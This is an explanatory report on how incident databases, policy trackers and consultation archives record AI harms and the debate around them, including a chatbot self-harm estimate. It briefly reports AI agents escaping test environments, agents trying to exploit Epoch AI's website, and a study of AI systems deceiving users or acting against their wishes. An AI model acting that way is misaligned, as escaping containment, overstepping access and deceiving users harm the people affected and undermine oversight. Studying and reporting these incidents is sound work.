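# Observatories for Tracking Public and Expert Deliberation about AI

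## What an observatory of deliberation would observe

An observatory of deliberation is a standing institution that records and analyses, over years, how people and experts argue about a technology. Such an observatory for artificial intelligence (AI) is still mostly an idea. Many organisations monitor AI in other ways, by logging accidents and misuse, listing new laws, scanning research for early signs of trouble, or polling the public. Any regularly updated public list or series of this sort is called a tracker.

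Trackers are useful for some questions. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms involving AI, grew by 148 entries from May through July 2026. Atherton (2026) sorted them by theme in *AI Incident Roundup*, including 27 on scams and impersonation, 25 on political influence operations and 18 on robotaxis and other machines in the physical world. He warned that the clusters partly reflect what he happened to research in those months. But neither an incident count nor a list of laws would show which worries about AI people were raising in 2023, who answered them, and which ones faded from discussion. A poll from 2023 would help identify the worries if the pollster asked about the right ones. The rest would have to be pieced together by hand from newspaper archives, consultation responses and conference reports.

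Old arguments about AI can become relevant again. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* reports that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, have recently escaped from their testing environments, and that this has intensified discussion of AI risk. Researchers had argued for years about whether AI systems would do this and how to contain them. Anyone writing containment rules now would want to know which of those arguments held up and how officials responded at the time, if they did.

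### Attention, opinion, argument and decision

A tracker of AI debate could record four quite different things, and it is easy to take one for another.

Attention is how much people say about a subject. The OECD's incident monitor lists about 18,000 AI incidents and hazards collected from the news. The OECD reports that coverage of incidents seems to have grown lately but has shrunk as a share of all AI news. Press attention to AI harms has therefore risen or fallen depending on the measure, and neither measure captures what the articles argued. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI systems that host discussion. It argues that developers should not rely on engagement metrics alone, but should test whether participants take in each other's perspectives, hold coherent preferences and move towards consensus.

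Opinion is what people answer when someone asks them. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed a panel of experts on European AI governance in mid-2024. In the first round, which drew 22 responses, 55% of the panel were especially concerned about concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, 46% about disinformation and 41% about algorithmic discrimination. Opinion figures like these leave out any worry that was not on the questionnaire, and they can include answers from people who have never thought about the subject.

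Arguments are the reasons people give one another. Ojanen and colleagues collected them alongside opinions by putting a text box under each question for the respondent's reasoning. The experts wrote so much that the researchers judged it beyond the scope of an article to reproduce the answers faithfully, so they published the main themes with selected quotations. This is normal for a journal article, but it shows how studies tend to report percentages in full and reasons only as samples. Software can preserve more of the reasons. *Stakeholder Suite* (2025) presents a system that stores the actors, topics and arguments of a public debate in one data model, which its developers tried out on several energy-infrastructure projects. They use a language model to filter out unsupported claims, and they found that it sometimes discards valid arguments when the context is ambiguous.

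A decision is what a government or company enacts. The European Union amended its AI Act through Regulation 2026/1744, the "AI Omnibus", and Colorado repealed and replaced its own AI statute. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites both. A list of laws records each change as a dated event, but readers can rarely tell from a statute's text which arguments persuaded the legislators or which objections they heard and set aside.

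These things can change independently. Newspapers may give a subject ten times the space without printing a new reason. Two people may both tell a pollster that they want stricter rules, one because she fears for her job and the other because he fears police surveillance, and a law about layoffs would satisfy only her. To connect argument with decision, an observatory needs two more terms. A concern is a distinct worry or hope about AI that an analyst can follow across sources and years. Uptake is a traceable response to a concern by a decision-maker. A refusal counts as uptake if it comes with reasons, but silence does not, even if the eventual law happens to suit the people who complained.

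### What counts as deliberation

Deliberation is the exchange of reasons about what should be done. A person who tells a pollster that AI worries her is only stating an opinion. Two neighbours are deliberating when one argues that the council should not let software screen benefit claims, because nobody could appeal against it, and the other replies that the present caseworkers are no easier to appeal against.

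The most organised form of public deliberation is the mini-public, in which a group of citizens, usually picked by lot, studies an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations. In a consultation, a government publishes a proposal and invites written comments from anyone. Most deliberation has no organiser and happens in newspapers, comment threads, workplaces and union meetings. Experts deliberate through advisory panels, formal assessments of a technology's effects, and open letters, such as the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

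Jane Mansbridge and seven other political theorists argued in 2012 that all these settings should be judged together, as a system, since no single forum has to do everything. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites their essay, and their view is useful for an observatory because an argument about AI often starts in one setting and is answered in another. The same paper cites an older essay, *Against Deliberation*, in which the political scientist Lynn Sanders objected that the demand for calm and reasoned speech favours people who already sound authoritative. She wanted room for personal testimony. If an observatory's analysts keep only statements that look like a policy brief, they will lose a warehouse worker's account of how the scheduling software affected her, which may contain the best reason anyone gave.

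The word "exchange" rules out more than it seems to. Citizens who send in comments and hear nothing back have given reasons but not exchanged them. *Lost in Translation* (2025) argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns about AI; one of the consultations it cites is Colombia's, from January 2024, on a roadmap for the ethical and sustainable adoption of AI. The questionnaire that Ojanen and colleagues ran is also a borderline case. It was a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey meant to bring out disagreement rather than settle it, and 29 experts took part in at least one round. But the experts did not know who else was on the panel, and in the second round they saw only general findings from the first, not each other's answers. An observatory would probably do better to record such cases, and note how much response participants received, than to argue over the definition.

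An observatory of deliberation monitors debates and assemblies that other people run. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists monitoring public debates as a separate function from participating in policymaking, and gives the example of an AI tool that summarizes for citizens what members of a large city's council have said.

### The dilemma of control and anticipatory governance

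The case for keeping such a record starts from what Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, society could still steer it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, steering has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the expense to people and institutions adjusting their behaviour around the technology, and to groups with an interest in its continuance obstructing control. Winickoff (2023), an OECD official, described policymakers' choice as one between "govern earlier", with rules that may be misguided and constrain innovation unnecessarily, and "govern later", when industry has already embedded the technology. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that the dilemma may be most apparent in AI, whose social risks are hard to forecast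 until companies have deployed systems at scale.

Collingridge wanted decisions that society can correct, rather than better forecasts. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling review his remedies: monitor and keep searching for error, keep several technical options open, prefer systems that tolerate mistakes, and reduce the dogmatism of experts. They complain that later writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but engage much less with these remedies.

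Anticipatory governance is the best-known attempt to work within the dilemma. David Guston, in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), describes it as a capacity, spread broadly through society, to act on many kinds of input and manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". It has three parts. Foresight means considering several plausible futures without committing to one. Engagement brings members of the public into discussion with the people who make and fund the technology. Integration brings social and ethical questions into the laboratory while researchers are still making choices. Guston wrote about nanotechnology, and he answers three complaints: that nanotechnology was too ill-defined to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that scholars who work so close to scientists become complicit in their hubris. The complaint about public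 ignorance has less force for AI, which people now meet in loan decisions, job applications and news feeds, but the complaint about ill-definedness may have more.

The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) turned the idea into advice for governments, and ministers welcomed it in Paris that April (OECD, 2024). Its five elements are guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. Strategic intelligence begins with scanning for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of developments that may become important. Officials then judge how much policy concern the technology deserves and assess it with a wider group of experts and citizens. Stakeholder engagement includes deliberative processes in which citizens and experts help write technology strategies.

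*Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) applies the framework to AI and puts observation under strategic intelligence. It distinguishes sentinel monitoring, which scans news, social media and research for weak signals, from real-time monitoring, which follows events as they happen. Its example of both is the OECD's incident monitor, which it acknowledges is most likely incomplete because it relies on media reports. It treats engagement separately, as newsletters and blogs, public consultations, and joint working groups. Officials therefore watch for signs of harm, and citizens and experts give their reasons, but the framework's key actions don't include keeping those reasons and rereading them later, which an observatory of deliberation would do.

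Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, found a related gap in earlier attempts to apply anticipatory governance to self-driving cars, solar geoengineering and carbon sequestration. They concluded that the organisers had built only the public-engagement part, each time as a one-off.

A continuous record would also help with Collingridge's search for error. Suppose a regulator dismisses a concern in 2023 because AI systems cannot yet act for long without supervision. Someone with the record can check in 2026 whether that is still true. Without the record, people may forget the reason for the decision and leave it in place. Analysts could also use the record to measure lead time, the interval between the first recorded appearance of a concern and the first decision that addresses it.

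*Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) follows Karl Popper in holding that a society cannot predict its own future knowledge, so an AI observatory can reveal only patterns of the past. This limit is probably more serious for an observatory that tracks debate than for one that tracks incidents, since people can argue at length about a danger that never arrives and overlook one that does.

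### What today's AI observatories watch

Most existing AI observatories track something other than debate. *Algorithms under scrutiny*, published by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, compares them to public health observatories: AI observatories track algorithms as epidemiologists track outbreaks. It gives them five functions, which are to map where organisations use AI systems and for what purpose, assess how the systems affect different groups, produce independent research, explain the findings to the public, and practise "epistemic justice", which means including kinds of knowledge that the dominant view of technology leaves out, such as Indigenous knowledge.

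Mapping and impact assessment study AI systems. Research and public explanation supply a debate with evidence. Epistemic justice comes closest to deliberation because it concerns whose reasons count, but an observatory that pursues it is taking part in the argument. The list does not include recording who argued what. HIIG's examples fit the same pattern. OECD.AI tracks AI policies and national strategies in 69 countries. The European Commission's AI Watch tracks markets, technical capabilities and policy. Canada's OBVIA studies social impacts, and Brazil's OBIA, which dates from 2024, emphasizes diverse kinds of knowledge and co-operation among countries of the Global South.

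The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to detect welfare fraud, and it disproportionately targeted low-income neighbourhoods and migrant communities until a court ruled that it violated human rights. HIIG cites this case and argues that an AI observatory could have identified the disparities earlier. An observatory of deliberation would instead have tracked who objected and on what grounds, how the ministry answered, whether its answer changed, and how long this took before the ruling.

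There are exceptions. In a 2020 survey of the first AI observatories, Aliman and colleagues mention an Italian project on the public reception of AI, which sounds closer to opinion than to argument, and a German one that covered social debates among other topics, including technological foresight and administration. Verma and Williams propose an observatory for AI in the nuclear industry, modelled on one for genome editing. It would support governance that takes account of the hopes, fears and concerns of different publics, but it would also have to find out how the industry uses AI.

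Companies may start tracking deliberation before public institutions do. The Stakeholder Suite paper considers it very likely that multinational corporations will equip their public affairs and corporate social responsibility departments with AI tools to monitor controversies.

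## How incident trackers turn harms into records

An analyst needs a dated record of harms to find out whether people argued about a harm before or after it happened. Three public databases come closest to providing one for AI, and all rely heavily on journalists. Their totals have grown quickly, but the growth is hard to interpret without knowing how an event becomes an entry.

### Three databases

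The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs the AI Incident Database and invites anyone to submit a report. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, while some set keyword alerts or use translation software to search the foreign press. Human editors then decide what counts as an incident and which reports to group together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. By mid-November 2026, the database's incident ID numbers had reached 1828.

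Each incident adds one to the total, whatever its scale. Incident 1824 covers a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Incident 1825 covers a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in the Japanese city of Toyooka without injuring anyone. Records can also be added late. Taipei prosecutors announced the scam indictments on 2 September 2026, but the report in the database is dated 14 November.

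The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software for work that volunteers do at the AI Incident Database. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that starts with Event Registry, a commercial service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". AIM takes the events that concern AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The software then classifies each article separately and gives the event the most common label, so an incident with three articles becomes a hazard if two of them describe only a danger. Another model writes a summary and tags from three articles. The software then compares the summary with the ten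 most similar ones already in AIM and decides whether to merge them.

The hazard category includes many public warnings. On 3 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) showed nine entries for the previous day. Six were hazards, and five of those were warnings from a British minister, the Swiss financial regulator, Elon Musk, the Greek prime minister and the US National Security Agency. Musk's entry lists death as the harm type. AIM therefore holds a partial and probably accidental record of public argument, showing who warned of what and when. It covers replies to these warnings much less well, because responses and updates are classed separately as "complementary information" and not counted as incidents or hazards.

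The third database is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC). Its curators choose the entries, which include controversies as well as harms. In one entry, a weapons-detection system at a Baltimore-area high school mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police then handcuffed him.

The three databases overlap. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged them as they stood in early September 2026 and removed hazards and duplicates, which left 9,001 separate incidents since 2016. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of these and AIM another 6,129, although AIM listed more than 17,000 entries at the time. Quoting AIM's headline total as a number of harms therefore greatly overstates what it contains.

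Sorting the entries by type of harm is another source of error, though perhaps a smaller one than it used to be. Allmendinger and colleagues compared a language model with a human coder on 100 incidents and got an agreement score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two people code incidents involving children. The two coders' agreement, on a related measure, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for what had gone wrong. The two studies used different categories, so the scores aren't evidence that software sorts incidents better than people do. The second study does suggest that people find it hard to agree on why a system failed, even with written rules.

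### The reporting funnel

Most harms never get as far as an editor or a classifier. Mengesha and colleagues describe the way into a database as a funnel with six filters:

1. Detection: the harm happens and someone could notice it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
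5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition.

A chatbot that insults an American user passes all six easily. The user takes a screenshot, it spreads, and the company apologises. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises the residents of certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, and no journalist covers it. The lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having named the pattern.

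Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 harms occur and each filter passes 60% of the harms that reach it. That leaves 600 after detection, then 360, 216, 130 and 78, and finally 47 in the database, or about 5%. If every filter passes 70% instead, the database gets 118 records, about two and a half times as many from the same number of harms. A single bad filter can also exclude almost an entire category. If people recognise only one harm in ten as involving AI, and the other filters stay at 60%, only 8 of the 1,000 reach the database. Epidemiologists estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing overlapping lists, and AI trackers could try the same.

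Whether people attribute a harm to AI probably depends on public debate. A parent is more likely to connect a child's distress with a chatbot after reading about a lawsuit over a similar case. Some of the growth in recorded incidents may therefore come from people learning from the debate what to look for. An analyst with a record of that debate could at least check whether reports of a given harm jumped after the public began discussing it.

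### Reporting, exposure and harm

Suppose the pass rate through the funnel stayed constant. A rising count could still mean either that AI systems had become more dangerous or that more people were using them. Treating the count as a product makes this explicit:

recorded incidents = share of harms that get reported × exposure × harms per unit of exposure

Exposure is the amount of activity in which a harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. If a robotaxi company doubles its mileage and its crash rate per mile stays the same, its crashes double.

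*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating advanced AI, cites the rise from 149 incidents in 2023 to 362 in 2025 as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety assurance. The paper also calls the counts severe underestimates. Both claims may be right, but the counts cannot establish the first, because AI use also grew. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly US users of AI chatbots, added up across services, rose sevenfold, from about 34 million in January 2024 to about 243 million in December 2025. The AI Incident Database covers far more than American chatbots, so the comparison is loose, but a 2.4-fold rise in incidents over roughly the same period looks much less alarming beside that growth.

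Researchers have tried several ways to separate the three factors. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) presents a model that divides the number of incidents by a proxy for exposure, adjusts for reporting delays, and uses Google search trends to identify spikes caused by public attention. For self-driving cars, the proxy is miles driven, from California's motor vehicle department, which is a sensible denominator. For deepfakes, it is the number of GitHub stars given to the main open-source tools. This seems much weaker, because one person with one copy of the software can make thousands of fakes.

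*Scheming in the wild* (2026) reports a search of public posts for cases of AI systems deceiving their users or acting against their wishes. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the first and last months of the search, posts that passed an initial screening rose 1.7-fold, while credible and distinct incidents rose 4.9-fold. The researchers used the posts as a benchmark for growth in reporting. Dividing the second figure by the first leaves a nearly threefold rise that extra posting doesn't explain. Some of that rise could still have come from people giving AI agents more work in those months.

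### A measured case: chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues offer a more general procedure. The analyst first writes a question in the form "Among [subjects] that [have the opportunity], how many [risk events] per [period]?" They adapted this template from a format that doctors use for clinical questions. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and grades the evidence for each. Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as a register of vehicle crashes. Tier 2 combines partial sources. Tier 3 is a range from experts. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the evidence is Tier 4 and the analyst gives no estimate. Incident databases supply only a minimum, since the true number of harms cannot be lower than the number on record.

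The two trends together place the question in one of four trajectories, each with its own policy advice.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating: urgent attention | Concentrating: targeted protection |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating: close monitoring | Receding: continue present measures |

When the data cannot settle the direction of a trend, the question is "unclassifiable".

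The main example is how often a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users sought support for them in 2024 and in 2025.

The incident databases were of little help. In the AI Incident Database, a language model found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were composite stories, including one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The 12 entries represent between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, depending on how the composites are counted. AIM had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed composite stories and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

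So they built the estimate from other sources. In October 2025 OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to the growing number of Americans using chatbots each week. At the start of 2024 that number was 34 million, which gives about 51,000 people a week. The total came to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The researchers also used grades OpenAI had published for its models' answers to work out that ChatGPT responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% of the time in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying the two series gives 2.4 million conversations with bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

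Harm rose 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about a third, which is classified as "mitigating". In the researchers' simulation, which made rough allowances for error, that classification had a probability of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

This improves on counting headlines, but much of it depends on one company. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the rate of bad answers, so dividing harm by exposure returns the rate of bad answers. The encouraging result therefore comes from OpenAI's grading of its own models, extended to every other chatbot. The 60% for early 2024 is an extrapolation, because OpenAI gave no figures for models older than GPT-4o. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although they are related, so the percentages are best treated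 as rough. Mengesha and colleagues point out that most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, and that companion services popular with teenagers may behave differently from ChatGPT.

The public dispute over chatbots and suicide began before these two years, and people could still disagree about what to do even if every number were right. A company could point to a falling rate of bad answers, while a bereaved parent could point to an increase of 1.6 million bad conversations from the year before, and the estimate gives no basis for deciding which figure should count for more.

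The method works poorly for deliberate harm. Mengesha and colleagues tried it on cyberattacks and deepfake scams and found both unclassifiable, because attackers don't announce themselves and nobody reports failed attempts.

### What the OECD's counts say about attention

The phrase "automated media discourse monitor" in the subtitle of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) describes it better than its title does. The Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put AIM's growth in 2025 at about 330 reports a month. The pace has since roughly doubled to about 745 a month, or 25 a day, with entries rising from about 17,629 on 15 September 2026 to 19,565 on 3 December. Some of the additions may be old, since the OECD has been reprocessing entries from before November 2024 with its current method.

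The monitor's website reports that coverage of AI harms is a shrinking share of all AI news, but this is less certain, since a presentation by the OECD (2026) at an AI conference in January described the share as stable. The two may differ because they cover different periods. According to both, coverage of AI harms has not grown faster than coverage of AI in general.

The share of AI events in the news that involve something going wrong is a poor measure of harm. It would fall if newspapers ran more stories about chip sales, even in a year when AI systems injured more people per user. It does measure how much of the public conversation about AI is about things going wrong. An observatory of deliberation can use it as a baseline for judging whether an argument spread because people found it persuasive or only because everyone was talking about AI more.

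The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 thematic clusters and finds increasing, intermittent and declining patterns in their share of coverage. The themes include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. A theme's share can fall even if the number of stories about it stays the same. If privacy accounts for 30 of 100 reports one month and 30 of 300 a few years later, its share drops from 30% to 10%. If the number of privacy stories did fall, the problem could have eased, or editors could have become used to it. Finding out which would require reading what people were saying about privacy as coverage declined.

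AIM is not well suited to that reading. It gathers articles about an event for four days, to catch the peak of coverage, and later articles are likely to end up as separate events. But the argument is often in the later articles. Mengesha and colleagues note that initial reports give way to analysis and trend pieces over months and even years. AIM also splits single stories into separate entries. Two entries for 12 September 2026 report that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for, or committed to, slower AI development, and they seem to describe the same announcement.

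### Blind spots and the duty to report

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that news-based databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events with articulate English-speaking victims and under-represent slow, diffuse harm. The size of this bias surely varies by subject.

Labour is one likely gap in coverage. Of the 17 most recent entries on AIM on 3 December 2026, two listed workers among those affected. One concerned a settlement over pirated books and the other a fake photograph of two South Korean actors on a date. None of the 17 was about pay, scheduling or job loss. These entries cover only two days, so they are weak evidence, but the OECD's definitions also suggest a gap. Its list of harms includes breaches of labour rights, which a lawful redundancy does not involve. Such a redundancy would have to qualify as harm to a community, and there may be no single event for a newspaper to report.

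Incident trackers record many harms to children, but rarely in the children's own words. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents involving minors, 1,143 of them from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. These records draw on journalism, lawsuits, regulators' actions and similar sources, which adults write. In 112 cases, the reports had too little detail for the researchers to tell what kind of harm the individual child had suffered. A 2025 survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues found that 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions. Incident trackers will mostly record those teenagers' experiences when something has gone badly enough for a lawyer or a reporter to get involved.

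Incident trackers miss fewer non-English reports than one might expect. AIM's recent entries come from Greece, Egypt, South Korea and Bosnia, among other places, and the AI Incident Database picked up the Toyooka accident from the city's website. But the database depends on volunteers who happen to read the language of a report or think to translate it.

As Mengesha and colleagues describe the law in May 2026, compulsory reporting would fill only a small part of these gaps. The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has to combine or publish the reports, and the definition of "serious incident" leaves out many harms that ordinary people would call serious. The AI Omnibus may have changed when some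 of these duties begin. California's SB 53 covers only a handful of developers of advanced AI, and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. New York's RAISE Act, which is similarly narrow, takes effect in January 2027. Neither state requires public disclosure.

These laws would mainly help with events like the recent escapes of AI agents from their test environments. Even then, companies still decide how, when and what to report, and governments are demanding change, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November. In late October, agents run by a safety-testing firm tried to exploit the website of the research group Epoch AI. The public learned the details from Epoch's own account, which left out the names of the models because Epoch had not verified them.

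US securities law requires public disclosure, but for the benefit of investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. The filings covered the risk types behind 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information or democratic processes. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. More disclosure might not be more informative. After American regulators issued guidance on cybersecurity risks in 2011, companies began listing those risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the disclosures became less predictive of later breaches.

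None of the laws would have required OpenAI to publish the 0.15% figure that the self-harm estimate depends on. For widespread private harms like this one, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and company data over individual incident reports. The OECD is developing an open submission process for AIM and plans to add court rulings and the decisions of supervisory authorities. Rulings would be especially useful for studying debate because a judge usually has to set out each side's arguments and explain why one side lost.

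## Policy trackers and public consultations

Policy trackers list official documents about AI, which may include a law or strategy that a government adopted in response to a harm. An observatory of deliberation would need these lists to find out which decisions followed which arguments. The arguments are mostly recorded elsewhere, many of them in the archives of public consultations.

### How a law becomes an entry

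Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) runs the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA). *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) describes its procedure in unusual detail. Staff look for candidate documents in official sources such as the US Federal Register, in other trackers, and in lists compiled by researchers. A screener decides whether each document "directly and substantively" addresses AI. If it does, the screener finds the authoritative text, records the title and date, and splits up any large law that deals with AI only in places, such as the annual US defence authorisation act. An annotator then reads each entry and decides which of 77 codes apply. The codes cover risks, harms, governance strategies, incentives to comply and the sectors affected. A second annotator also reads the entry,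 and the two discuss any disagreement.

Arnold and colleagues had two separate pairs of annotators code the same 21 documents. Agreement averaged 0.83 but ranged from 0.43 to 1 depending on the code. A trend in a code with low agreement could therefore partly reflect who did the coding.

AGORA's screeners ignore mentions of AI in the "findings" that open many congressional bills and in the explanatory text that agencies publish with new regulations, and its annotators code only the operative text, the part with legal effect. This suits a database of what the law requires, but it makes AGORA less useful for studying debate, because lawmakers and agencies give their reasons in the findings and explanatory text. US agencies also answer public comments in the explanatory text. AGORA stores the full text of its entries, so some of this material may be there, but nobody has coded it.

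The OECD's Policy Navigator relies on national contact points, officials who supply information about their own country's policies. *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator* puts its size at over 1,300 initiatives. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025), the tool's own page, invites visitors to report missing policies. A ministry probably has more reason to submit a new strategy than to report that it has dropped an old one.

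The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) compiles its *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* using its own contributors and tips from readers. Simpson, Denney and colleagues warn in the tracker that it covers only some jurisdictions and not every initiative within them. Overton is a much larger index of policy documents on every subject, including those from think tanks. It also extracts the research and other policy documents that each one cites.

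| | What gets in | How it is updated | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy Navigator** | Public AI policies and initiatives | Contact points supply entries; each entry shows when it last changed | Over 1,300 initiatives, more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations |
| **AGORA** | Written instruments that directly and substantively address AI | Staff search, screen and code continuously | 168 fully coded entries in July 2024, over 1,000 documents by 2026; mostly US |
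| **IAPP tracker** | AI laws and policies in selected jurisdictions | Contributors and readers' tips; comprehensive update in February 2026 | Countries on six continents; full content for members only |
| **Overton** | Documents written mainly for or by policymakers | Regular collection from 2,534 sources | 17.5 million documents in June 2025 |

Overton's coverage is uneven despite its size. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that 40.0% of Overton's documents come from the United States and 67.1% are in English. Spanish accounts for 9.3%, French for 6.0% and Japanese for 4.1%, and the other 70 languages make up the rest. Governments supply 85.7% of the documents.

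Overton's citation data could help trace an argument from a research paper into government, but Overton identifies research citations in only 4.7% of government documents, compared with 31.0% of think-tank documents. It finds references by matching them against Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and the matching works best on Western reference styles. A Japanese ministry's report may therefore show no citations in Overton either because its officials ignored the research or because the software failed to read the footnotes.

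AGORA's main omission is general laws that also apply to AI, such as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. It excludes them deliberately, because there would be no obvious place to stop, but it would include a regulation that applies that act to discriminatory AI. This exclusion affects the results of *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which compares 684 US federal documents from AGORA with the judgments of 272 experts. The paper finds that finance and healthcare get less attention than the experts' ratings of their vulnerability would suggest. It does not conclude that these sectors lack rules. Banks and hospitals are subject to a great deal of general law that the count leaves out.

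### What a list of instruments leaves out

Most trackers favour proposals that succeed. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) collected 99 AI bills with known outcomes for *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, and 61 of them had failed. These are not a random sample of the world's bills, but they suggest how much an archive of adopted laws would miss. AGORA includes many proposed US federal laws, although its staff gave priority to adopted ones. Because Hung and colleagues analysed enacted and proposed documents together, they describe their results as a measure of documentary attention. For an observatory, a bill that failed after a long fight may be a better record of disagreement than one that passed with little discussion.

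Entries also differ greatly in legal force. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined individual provisions of laws, guidance and strategies and found that only 22% were in binding law. Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) describes a separate database of 734 AI policy instruments, of which 24 were laws or binding agreements. Schwab and colleagues criticize trackers such as the OECD's and the IAPP's for recording which instruments exist and their status, but not who must do what or the consequences of not complying.

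Enforcement and litigation are therefore hard to follow in these lists. The court ruling against SyRI, the Dutch welfare-fraud detection system, changed what the government could do, but it was not a new law or strategy. AGORA also leaves out all unwritten governance and much informal governance. A regulator's phone call that persuades a company to withdraw a product may matter more than a published guideline, but no tracker will list it.

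A gap in a tracker is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that no policy exists or that nobody looked for one. Ford, Rane and Leavy (2026) collected documents from 68 jurisdictions for *Navigating Global AI Regulation* but had only one document for 45 of them. They attribute this to differences in regulatory approach and in what was available, not to how active the regulators were. Igarapé counted 98 new policies in 2023 and 77 in 2024, but the institute suspects that its sources were out of date. Schwab and colleagues partly address the problem by recording a confirmed absence as a finding, so that later analysts can distinguish it from a gap in the search.

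### What consultation archives hold

Consultation archives, at least where governments publish them, contain the reasons that policy trackers lack. *Lost in Translation*, by Susan Aaronson and Michael Moreno, compares consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia, chosen partly because all three governments had published comments. Canada, for example, withholds comments for privacy reasons. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, and Colombia asked about a draft national roadmap. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about AI models whose weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, anyone can download.

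| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open for comment** | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| **Submissions** | 510, of which 447 published | 326 | 73 |
| **Individuals** | 161 | 241 | 1 |
| **Companies or private sector** | 106 | 30 | 18 |
| **Universities and research groups** | 66 | 25 | 42 |
| **Non-profits and civil society** | 65 | 17 | 3 |
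| **Trade associations** | 30 | 9 | not listed |
| **Public bodies** | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| **Other** | 14 | 4 | 1 |

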